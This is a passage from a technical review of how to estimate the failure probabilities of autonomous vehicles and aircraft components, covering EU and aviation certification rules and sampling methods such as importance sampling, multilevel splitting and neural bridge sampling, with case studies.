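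But the manufacturer chooses the criteria for showing this. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure, and allows other metrics and methods if they also demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in 300 million miles, compared with Strigini's reference figure of about one in 100 million for human drivers. The footnote's figure is a total for all causes, whereas the aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately.

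When the regulation was a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for its criteria to demand a higher level of safety than current accident data show, and to include serious injuries as well as deaths. The final regulation requires manufacturers to take accident data, careful human drivers and the state of the art into account. But its definition of unreasonable risk requires only that the vehicle be no worse than a human-driven one, and the footnote covers only deaths.

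Most of the detailed requirements are set scenarios. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The crosswalk car from the first section stops safely when its sensors are free of noise, so it could pass a single test of this kind despite the failures that Delecki and colleagues found.

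For another car that cuts in, the regulation calculates when a crash is avoidable. It assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. If the gap is closing at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the critical time to collision is:

13.9 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 ≈ 1.41 seconds

If the other car cuts in with more time than this, and was visible for long enough beforehand, the driverless vehicle must avoid it. If there is less time, the regulation allows for a collision. The formula helps define what counts as a failure, but does not limit how often failures may occur. It has the same purpose as the Mobileye proposal, under which a car is also not blamed for crashes it could not have prevented.

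Besides these tests, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, and checks that any simulations used are credible. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in service.

The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which prepares for unlimited sales of self-parking cars. These cars previously came under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The amendment adds a list of tests for them. In one, testers place the smallest object the car must detect behind a curve or on a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass mark. The car must avoid hitting anything in its path, and the allowance for late cut-ins does not apply.

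The footnote about deaths per hour did not change. When the Commission wanted more assurance before allowing large numbers, it added scenarios rather than asking for a better estimate of p. That may be sensible in a car park, where these systems are limited to 30 km/h and fairly few situations are possible, but the decision is weaker evidence of what the Commission would want for city streets.

The Commission has also been working on international rules. Its 2024 slide presentation, *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series*, gives 2026 as the target for a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. The March amendment changes several definitions to fit the UN framework under development.

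Manufacturers also use voluntary standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in fog. It leaves the developer to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 covers the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such standards for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions and neglecting its effect on surrounding traffic.

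| Rule or standard | Numerical risk target | Set scenarios | Structured argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1309, equipment failures | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition, in guidance | No | Safety assessment |
| DO-178C, aircraft software | None | No, developers test against their own requirements | Evidence about the development process |
| EU 2022/1426, driverless vehicles | Manufacturer's choice, with 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indication | Yes | Safety concept, with an audit |
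| EU 2026/481, automated parking | Same as above | Yes, with extra tests | Same as above |
| ISO 21448 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Yes |
| UL 4600 | None | None | Safety case |

The United States has no equivalent approval step, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In a 2019 paper from the US Department of Transportation, *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gavin proposed a statistical pass mark for driverless cars. A car that failed no more than one of 425 tests would demonstrate "85% reliability" with 95 per cent confidence.

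The calculation behind this appears to count each test as 128,153 miles of driving, the distance an average car covers in 10.8 years, so the 425 tests would count as 54 million miles. A few minutes on a test track or in a simulator can't provide that much evidence unless the engineer knows how often the tested situation occurs on real roads, which requires P0.

### A licensing test and a crash rate

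Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, propose that an independent body give driverless cars two tests. They believe that set scenarios alone are not enough, and that deciding whether a car would benefit society requires an unbiased estimate of its crash rate.

*Driver Licensing Test* consists of 14 scenarios that account for 71.5 per cent of crashes in the urban conditions it considers. For each scenario, it uses recorded traffic to work out what the car might face, including 11,701 real cut-ins for the cut-in scenario. It grades every case by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers brake in the same situation. It leaves out trivial cases and those that no human driver could handle, and chooses more test cases from the high-risk range. The car runs each case three times, and fails if it has one collision in any run of any scenario.

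The *Driving Intelligence Test* puts the car into simulated traffic for whole trips. Liu and colleagues first checked that their simulated human drivers crash at a realistic rate, and found 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They then made dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers more common and used importance sampling to correct the resulting crash rate.

Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, underwent both tests. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and failed 224 of the 723 cases across all scenarios. The failures were very unevenly spread. The system avoided a pedestrian on a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but hit a pedestrian who was crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33. It crashed in all 51 cases where an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

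In the second test, the software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of the university's test site. The estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. Some of these crashes were bumps at less than 5 miles per hour, which human drivers may often not report, but underreporting is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Failing the licensing test shows that the software is not ready, and the list of scenarios gives its developers somewhere to start, but only the crash rate shows how far the software is from human performance. The simulated traffic also exposed faults the set scenarios had missed. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck when another vehicle edged into a particular position beside it. The researchers reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

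Autoware's crash rate was easy to measure, however, because it crashed about once every 330 miles. Ordinary simulation, without importance sampling, would soon have revealed the problem. The method is meant for estimating much lower rates, such as that of a system as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once every 330,000 miles.

Liu and colleagues also ran the licensing test on a real Tesla with Full Self-Driving software, which passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios. They rightly present this only as a demonstration that the test works on a track. Ten passes are weak evidence of safety. Even if the cases had been random draws from P0, a car that failed a quarter of the time would have a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten.

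### A failure probability for a runway detector

In a closer example from aviation, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates the failure probability p of a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Xwing, a company working on an autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the research, and two of its executives are co-authors.

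The disturbances are the aircraft's approach angle and its distance from the runway. Under P0, the angle is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Distances range up to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely because the aircraft needs the detector most when it is close to the runway. A flight simulator generates an image for each angle and distance, and the run is a failure if the detector doesn't find the runway in the image. The result is either yes or no, so a search has no graded safety measure to follow.

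The method works around this with a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts where the network will fail and how uncertain each prediction is. It has four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to the runs completed so far.
2. Choose three new inputs. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one is a random draw from the predicted failure distribution.
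3. Run the simulator on these inputs and fit the surrogate again.
4. After the last round, use the surrogate to predict the outcome at 250,000 points on a grid, weight each point by P0, and add up the weights of the predicted failures.

The choices in step 2 also take P0 into account, so early runs concentrate on likely conditions. Later runs spread over the whole range.

With 999 simulator runs, Moss and colleagues found 571 failures in several separate regions and estimated p at 5.8 × 10⁻³. Drawing 999 runs directly from P0 would have produced about six failures. The estimate settled after a little over 400 runs.

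Nobody knows the true p for the detector, so the evidence that the method is accurate comes from three artificial problems with known answers. With 999 runs, the method's error was below 1 per cent on each problem, while choosing inputs uniformly at random gave errors between 5 and 26 per cent.

Another experiment, with 90 runs on a problem with two separate failure regions, showed why the method needs several ways of choosing inputs. Drawing inputs only from the predicted failure distribution produced the most failures, in 71 per cent of runs, but the estimate was wrong by 22 per cent. Using all three ways of choosing inputs produced failures in only 30 per cent of runs, with an error of 4 per cent.

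So far the method has been applied to a problem with only two disturbances, which makes sampling easier. A grid with 500 points in each dimension is manageable for two disturbances but infeasible for the 600 numbers in the crosswalk example. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for larger problems. They also stress that the estimate depends largely on P0, which they chose by hand and would prefer to learn from flight data.

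This p also measures something different from the limit in 25.1309. It is the probability of missing the runway in one image, whereas the regulation concerns the effect on the aircraft per flight hour. Successive images show almost the same view from almost the same angle, so a network that misses one will probably miss the next. This is the problem that Strigini described. Multiplying the probabilities for four misses in a row would hide it, because the result, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, is close to the limit for a catastrophe but is correct only if the misses are independent.

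Moss and colleagues report that the method supplements the usual DO-178C procedures in the FAA certification process for the cargo aircraft. This shows that a company found the number worth presenting, but not that the FAA required it or would accept it in place of evidence about how the developers built the software.

### Where the premise holds

For equipment failures in large aircraft, certification rules come close to requiring a probability of failure. Manufacturers need a credible argument that each catastrophic condition occurs only about once in a billion flight hours. Even for these failures, the number is guidance and is never sufficient alone.

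European rules for driverless vehicles require a probability of failure to some extent, because showing that a vehicle is no riskier than a human-driven one takes some estimate of how often it causes harm. But the manufacturer chooses the measure, and most of the specific requirements concern predefined scenarios and the quality of the safety argument.

For software and learned components, the claim is a reasonable proposal for what the rules should say, because fixed scenarios can miss faults and process evidence is weaker for neural networks. However, the Michigan test measured a failure probability of several in a thousand per mile, and the runway study measured several in a thousand per image. To require a number, regulators would need methods that work when failures are thousands or millions of times rarer.

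None of these rules requires samples from p*. A manufacturer who could calculate p another way would satisfy any of the numerical targets without producing a varied set of failures. The regulatory case for sampling from p* therefore depends on whether sampling is a good way to obtain p.

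## How do sampled failures yield a probability?

Naive Monte Carlo estimates the probability of failure as the fraction of runs from P0 that fail. It works with any simulator, and its only real drawback is the number of runs it needs.

### The cost of naive Monte Carlo

Suppose k out of N runs fail, so the estimate is k/N. Each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, so the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. For a tiny probability, what matters is the error relative to p. An error of one in a million is disastrous if p is itself one in a million, and irrelevant if p is one in ten. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error:

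ε = √((1 − p) / (pN))

Solving for N gives the cost:

N = (1 − p) / (pε²)

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10 per cent, N is about 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.01), or 100 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction. To be 95 per cent confident of an error below 10 per cent, the engineer would need almost four times as many runs.

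One of the simulators that Sinha and colleagues used took up to a minute per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take a single processor about 190 years. The two-corner example, with p = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, would need about 27 million runs.

The number of runs needed is proportional to 1/p, so a system that is ten times safer takes ten times as long to test. The number of runs does not depend on the number of disturbances, so the 600-dimensional crosswalk problem needs no more runs than a two-dimensional problem with the same p. Faster methods usually do need more runs as the number of disturbances grows.

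### Importance sampling

The failure probability is the nominal density added up over all failing runs. Let F(x) equal 1 if run x fails and 0 if it does not. For any other density q that is positive wherever a failure is possible,

p = ∫ F(x) P0(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [P0(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The two integrals are equal because q cancels. The second one is an average over runs drawn from q, so the engineer can draw N runs from q, the proposal, and calculate

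p̂ = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P0(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is the *weight* of a run. If the proposal makes a failure a thousand times more likely than it is under P0, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for every permitted q, but its variance depends heavily on q.

In the two-corner example, a sensible proposal draws half its runs from a normal distribution centred on (3, 3) and the other half from one centred on (−3, 3), both with variance one. A quarter of these runs fail, compared with one in 274,000 under P0. A failure at the tip of a corner has a weight of about 0.00025. The variance of the estimate can be calculated exactly in this example, and a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 1,800 runs, compared with 27 million when sampling from P0.

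Choosing this proposal requires knowing where the failures are. An engineer who centred every draw on the right-hand corner would almost always report half the true probability, like the engineer in the earlier example who knew about only one of two tails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*.

The method is also used outside research on driverless cars. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) recommends it for estimating how often aircraft would come dangerously close to each other, with a statistical model of airspace encounters as P0.

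### Why the failure distribution is the ideal proposal

The 1,800-run proposal still has some error because three quarters of its runs are safe and its failures have very different weights. A failure at (4, 4) has about 1/400 the weight of one at (3, 3). The error would disappear if every run failed and every failure had the same weight.

This is exactly what happens when the proposal is the failure distribution. For a failing run, p*(x) = P0(x)/p, so

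w(x) = P0(x) / p*(x) = P0(x) / (P0(x)/p) = p

Every draw is a failure with weight p, so the average weight is p even if the engineer draws only one run.

No other proposal gives zero variance. The variance is zero only if F(x)w(x) has the same value for every draw, and that value must be p because the estimate is correct on average. So q(x) must equal P0(x)/p at every failing run. Those densities add up to one, which leaves no probability for safe runs.

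As the first section mentioned, engineers can't use p* directly, because its density contains p and they need that density to calculate the weights.

The obstacle is computing the density of p*. An engineer can draw samples from p* without knowing p by using a *Markov chain*, which changes a failing run slightly at random and then accepts or rejects the change. That decision depends only on the ratio of two densities, and p cancels out of the ratio. But the engineer cannot calculate p from even a perfect set of samples, because each sample's weight is p itself.

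In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck in a simulation where another vehicle cut in front of it and noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Naive Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. A search based on reinforcement learning produced collisions in 94.6 per cent of its 300 runs, and a sampler based on a diffusion model did so in about 3 per cent.

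The two percentages show how often each sampler produces a collision. Turning them into an estimate of the failure probability p would require the weight of every run. Warner and colleagues didn't need that estimate, because they wanted to find and diagnose failures. With no failures in 2,000 naive runs, p is below 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Sampling failures well and estimating p are nevertheless almost the same task. If a sampler is close to p* and the engineer can calculate its density, its weights are nearly constant and the estimate is accurate. Some methods don't need the density. They move a population of runs from P0 to the failure region in stages, record how much probability is lost at each stage, and end with both an estimate of p and samples from p*. However, FORM and the surrogate method used for the runway detector estimate p without sampling from p*, the first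 from a single point and the second on a grid.

### The cross-entropy method

O'Kelly and colleagues looked for a good proposal within a family of distributions that have known formulas. Their search procedure, the *cross-entropy method*, comes from the operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at the start can be P0.
2. Sort the runs by safety measure and set a temporary threshold so that the least safe 1 per cent fall at or below it. If this would put the threshold below γ, use γ instead.
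3. Weight each run at or below the temporary threshold by P0 divided by the current proposal.
4. Choose the member of the family that best fits the weighted runs, and make it the new proposal.
5. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches γ. Then draw a new batch from the final proposal and apply the importance sampling formula.

The temporary threshold is needed because the first batch will usually contain no failures. The "best fit" in step 4 is the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, finding the best fit means moving the centre to the weighted average of the selected runs.

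That simple rule works poorly on the two corners. The average of all failures is roughly (0, 3.28), which lies between the corners in a region where the system is safe. A normal distribution centred there, with variance one, needs about 160,000 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent. This is still far fewer than 27 million, but about 90 times as many as a proposal with a centre at each corner needs.

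A mixture of several normal distributions can represent several failure modes. However, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that the estimates become less stable when the failure region has more than one mode.

Small mismatches between the proposal and P0 also compound in high dimensions. If the disturbances are independent, the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per disturbance. With 500 disturbances, a 2 per cent mismatch in each ratio, all in the same direction, multiplies the weight by about 20,000. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the proposal close to P0, which also kept the simulated drivers reasonably realistic.

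### A simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the car under test and five other cars. X contained the starting positions, angles and speeds of the cars, and 404 weights from the last layer of the neural network that drove the other five. The researchers had trained such networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, so changing the weights produced different styles of driving. The safety measure f was the shortest time to collision during the run.

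The paper tests two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding) and one that also used camera images. For the lidar system, the cross-entropy method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. For the camera system, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events. The paper reports an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times.

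In the lidar system results, this varies with how rare the event is. Probabilities are in units of 10⁻⁵, with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold (seconds) | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

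The cross-entropy method has no advantage at a threshold of 0.20 seconds, where about one run in 500 is dangerous, and becomes useful only for rarer events.

The speed-up is also smaller than it seems, because the comparison appears to leave out the runs used to find the proposal. For the lidar system, finding it took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 in total, before the 100,000 in the table. If the variance falls by a factor of 16, those 600,000 runs give the same precision as 1.6 million naive Monte Carlo runs, but if it falls by a factor of two, naive Monte Carlo would have needed only 200,000 runs. The camera system needed only 20,000 runs to find its proposal, so the comparison is fairer there.

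The cross-entropy method may also under-cover the failures. Its estimate is lower than the long naive run's at three of the four thresholds, by about 2.5 standard errors at 0.19 seconds. The four rows share the same runs, so the three low estimates may come from the same chance error.

The proposal surrounded the tested car with other vehicles and made the ones behind it 20 per cent faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers defined f using time to collision measured from the centre of the car, which gave a sideswipe a lower score than a crash at the front or rear.

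### Adaptive multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs no formula for the proposal. The idea goes back to work by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris in 1951 on the transmission of particles. It splits one rare event into a series of fairly common ones, using levels L₁ > L₂ > … > γ that become steadily more dangerous:

p = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ given f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ γ given the level before it)

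In the *adaptive* version, the simulation results determine the levels:

1. Draw N runs from P0 and sort them by safety measure.
2. Discard a fixed share of the runs, starting with the safest. The score at the cut-off becomes the next level, and the share that remains estimates the next factor in the product.
3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
4. Move each copy with a Markov chain so that it differs from the original. Reject any change that puts the run back above the level. Accept the others in a way that preserves the relative probabilities under P0.
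5. Repeat until the level reaches γ, and multiply the factors together.

The two-corner example has an exact solution for every level, because the probability that f is at or below a negative number L is 2Φ(L)². If the engineer keeps the most dangerous 10 per cent each time, the levels are:

| Level L | Share of runs that reach it from the previous level | Probability of reaching it from P0 |
|---|---|---|
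| −0.76 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −1.47 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −2.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| −2.45 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| −2.84 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| −3 | 0.364 | 0.00000364 |

None of the six shares is hard to estimate. If every run were independent, a population of about 4,700 would give a relative error of 10 per cent, for a total of 28,000 runs. In practice, a copy needs several Markov chain steps to move away from the original, and each step is another simulator run. With ten steps per copy, the total rises to a little over 200,000 runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 130 times as many. The engineer also does not have to know where the corners are.

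The advantage of splitting over naive Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. If p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, naive Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as much computation. Splitting needs only about 2.25 times as much, because its computation grows with the square of log p, provided that the Markov chain still explores well. This condition matters because Norden and colleagues note that the failure modes the method finds depend on the size of the population and on how freely the chain moves.

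Subset simulation, the method from structural engineering, uses the same product. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version that saves the simulator's full state whenever a run reaches the next level, then continues several copies from that point. This suits systems that move towards failure gradually, but the simulator must be able to stop and restart.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

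Norden and colleagues used adaptive splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. At the time, it was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles. They describe their work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system of this kind.

In each run, the car drove among five others on a highway in the CARLA driving simulator for up to 10 seconds. The disturbances were the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures included some very near misses as well as crashes.

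About one run in 10,000 failed. At an average speed of around 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers about 200 metres, so the rate is about one dangerous event per 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles).

Norden and colleagues checked the method against 160,000 naive runs. For events with a probability below one in 1,000, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10. For more common events, naive Monte Carlo was better.

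They then trained a *normalizing flow* on the failures found by splitting. This is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, so its density remains easy to calculate and it can serve as an importance sampling proposal. The flow's estimates had about 100 times less variance than naive Monte Carlo for times to collision of up to one second. This comparison did include the runs needed to build the proposal, so it is more convincing than the highway result from 2018.

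The failures fell into four clusters, which differed in weather (direct sun or rain) and in the relative speed of the vehicles (low or high). The vision system misjudged the lane boundaries in rain and sometimes failed to detect the car ahead in direct sun.

Norden and colleagues report that the median likelihood of the rain failures was twice that of the sun failures. This compares typical individual failures, so rain doesn't necessarily cause twice as many failures as sun. These likelihoods are densities, and neither a group's median density nor the density of its most likely failure gives the group's total probability.

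One of the sun failures revealed a fault that testing the parts separately would have missed. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner gave this uncertainty too little weight. It relied on an estimate that placed the other car too far ahead, and accelerated into it.

The rate of one event per 1,250 miles probably makes OpenPilot look worse than it was on real roads. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which the simulator could not model and which might have prevented some of the crashes. The simulation also left out the system that monitors whether the driver is paying attention. Norden and colleagues had little to compare the rate with except companies' reports of how often human drivers took control. Comma AI's own figure was once per hour of driving. Companies define these takeovers differently, and few takeovers would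 have ended in a crash.

### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting discards every run above the level, whether it is just above or completely safe. Its Markov chain also tries random changes without using the slope of the safety measure. Sinha and colleagues developed *neural bridge sampling* to improve on both points.

It replaces the levels with a penalty that becomes steadily stricter. At stage k, the density of a run, before rescaling, is

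ρₖ(x) = P0(x) × exp(−βₖ × max(0, f(x) − γ))

A failing run keeps its full density under P0, while a safe run loses more density the further it is from failing. When β = 0, the resulting density is P0, and as β grows, it approaches p* without the factor of 1/p.

Let Zₖ be the total of ρₖ over all runs. Z₀ is one, and each stage has a smaller total than the one before. The failure probability is then

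p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (share of the final population that fails)

The method runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from P0.
2. Increase β until Z falls to about 30 per cent of its previous value.
3. Resample the population so that runs closer to failure appear more often.
4. Move each run with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain that treats the run as a moving particle. The slope of f pushes the particle towards failure, and P0 pulls it back towards ordinary conditions.
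5. Train a normalizing flow that maps the population onto a standard normal distribution.
6. Estimate the ratio of the new total to the old one, and return to step 2 until enough of the population fails.

Step 6 gives the method its name. Instead of relying on one population, it uses both neighbours:

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over population k − 1) ÷ (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over population k)

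The estimate is accurate if the two distributions overlap well. The flow improves this overlap by making all the populations roughly alike. It also makes odd-shaped regions easier for the Markov chain to explore.

Sinha and colleagues chose the two-corner example to show why following the slope of f is not enough. Gradient descent pushes all the runs onto the line x1 = |x0|, which destroys information about how probable they were. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids this because it preserves volume as it moves them.

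### Rockets, racing cars and a verified controller

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on six problems, using between 71,000 and 111,000 simulator runs for each, and gave the other methods the same number of runs. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the mean-square error they report.

| Problem | p | Naive Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Bridge sampling without the flow | Neural bridge sampling |
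|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling has the lowest error in every row, but ten trials are too few to measure the errors precisely, so small differences between the methods mean little. For naive Monte Carlo, the formula for ε gives the error that many trials would show, which is 79 per cent for MountainCar and 69 per cent for Rocket 1. The ten trials gave 49 and 105 per cent.

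MountainCar is the toy car from the first section, with the formally verified controller and a slightly random starting speed. Its failure region is a thin, sharply curved shape that is hard for Markov chains to explore. Even in this two-dimensional problem, splitting did worse than naive Monte Carlo, as did bridge sampling without the flow, which means more sophisticated methods are not always safer choices.

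In the rocket problem, Sinha and colleagues compared two rocket designs to choose between them, and asked whether either failed less than once in 100,000 landings. Each rocket had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad despite gusts of wind, which they modelled with 100 random numbers. Rocket 1's booster thrusters had 15 per cent of the main engine's thrust, compared with 10 per cent for Rocket 2, but stronger thrusters leave less capacity for payload.

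Naive Monte Carlo was enough to rule out Rocket 2, which failed about 24 times in 100,000, but it could not determine whether Rocket 1 met the target. Neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that Rocket 1 did not meet it, failing 2.3 times in 100,000. Judging by their errors in the table, the other two adaptive methods could probably have shown this too. The engineers would then know that they needed a larger pad or a better rocket. The sampled failures also showed that gusts at high and medium altitude caused most of the missed landings.

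In the last two problems, a program drives a car around a randomly generated track using only images. AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer had nearly equal average scores, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer had a disastrous run, with a score of 150 or less, about 2.6 times as often. It also had two distinct failure modes, while WorldModelRacer had only one.

The reference values for the two racers come from two million naive runs each, which corresponds to about 50 disastrous runs for one and 19 for the other. The difference is real, but the ratio of 2.6 is uncertain. The racing simulator could not supply the slope of f, so Sinha and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model of the simulator. The errors of 48 and 35 per cent are much larger than those for the rockets.

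### Newer estimators

Recent work mostly tries to cover several failure modes or to use fewer runs.

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, fit a proposal in stages, as in the cross-entropy method, and use a normalizing flow to make it flexible. The proposal is a mixture of several normal distributions that all pass through the same flow. A penalty pushes the components apart so that they don't all converge on the same failures. During training, some runs also come from a broad distribution, in case the mixture has missed a failure region.

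On a test function with 100 disturbances and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, the new method's repeated estimates varied by 6 per cent, using 72,000 evaluations each. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 800 million evaluations for the same precision. Estimates from REIN, an earlier flow-based method, varied by 12 per cent, and those from subset simulation by 23 per cent. With 300 disturbances, estimates from the new method and REIN both varied by about 13 per cent.

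Another of their tests shows how much the form of the proposal matters. A system fails when the product of two disturbances is above 10 or below −10, which creates four separate failure regions. A proposal with four components had a typical error of 2 per cent. With two components the error was 49 per cent, and making each training batch ten times larger only reduced it to 38 per cent. An engineer testing a black box doesn't know how many failure regions there are, so choosing the number of components is partly guesswork.

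In a test with 51 disturbances, REIN's average estimate was 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, although the true value was 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. Its repeated estimates differed from one another by only about 3 per cent, so they gave no warning that they were all too low. (The paper also reports a logarithmic error for this test that implies a much bigger miss, so the exact size is unclear.)

Helal and Elvira had also worked on multiple failure modes in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), which combines importance sampling with the nested levels of subset simulation.

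When a single run takes a lot of computation, even 72,000 runs are far too many. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses a fast statistical model of the safety measure, as Moss and colleagues did for the runway detector. Older methods of this kind use some runs to train the model and then more for importance sampling, whereas this method uses the same runs for both.

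*Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) reduces computation by combining simulations with different levels of detail. Many fast runs, with long time steps or only some of the system's variables, give a rough probability. A few detailed runs then estimate the correction. In a test with five variables, this method gave lower errors than naive Monte Carlo or subset simulation.

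The usual error bars pose a further problem for certification because they are approximations that become exact only as the number of runs grows. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* offers a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. The engineer can state a margin of error and how much confidence in it the random draws justify. This is closer to what an approval authority could write into a rule.

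The new flow-based method has not yet been shown to work on an autonomous system. Helal and Elvira tested it only on mathematical functions with known answers, some of which they obtained from ten billion naive runs. No one could do that many runs on a driving simulator that takes a minute for each, so an engineer who applied the method to a real driving program would have no true value to check its estimate against.

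## Do samplers find failures that a search for one failure misses?

In simulation, samplers do find failures that a search misses, but the experiments are few, and the searches in them aimed at a single failure. Those searches sometimes missed a whole failure mode and sometimes only the many variants of a failure they had found.

### Why a search settles on one failure

A search maximises a score, and in most searches a failure's score doesn't depend on which failures the program has already found. In the two-corner example, (3, 3) and (−3, 3) tie for most likely failure. A program that has found a failure near (3, 3) can improve its score by moving closer to that point. To reach the other corner, it would have to cross the safe region, where every run scores badly. The best score in the other corner is the same, so staying in one corner is a correct solution to the problem the engineer posed.

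If one corner were more likely than the other, the search could also settle in the wrong one, as in Breitung's example.

### Adaptive stress testing

Koren and colleagues' crosswalk search from the first section is an example of *adaptive stress testing*, the most common alternative to samplers. Koren and colleagues penalised disturbances by their distance from the average. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead scores them by the logarithm of their probability density under P0. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely failure. Every failing run also earns the same bonus, so once the program has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

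For simulators that hide their internal state, Lee and colleagues let the program choose only the seeds of the random number generator. It chose them with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and uses most of its runs on branches that have scored well, with some reserved for branches it has rarely tried. Replaying the seeds that led to a failure reproduces it exactly.

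*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for wanting the most likely failure. It may reveal a failure mode that engineers can fix, and it sets an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But the bound applies to the density of a single run, not to p, which was far larger in the earlier example with 100 disturbances.

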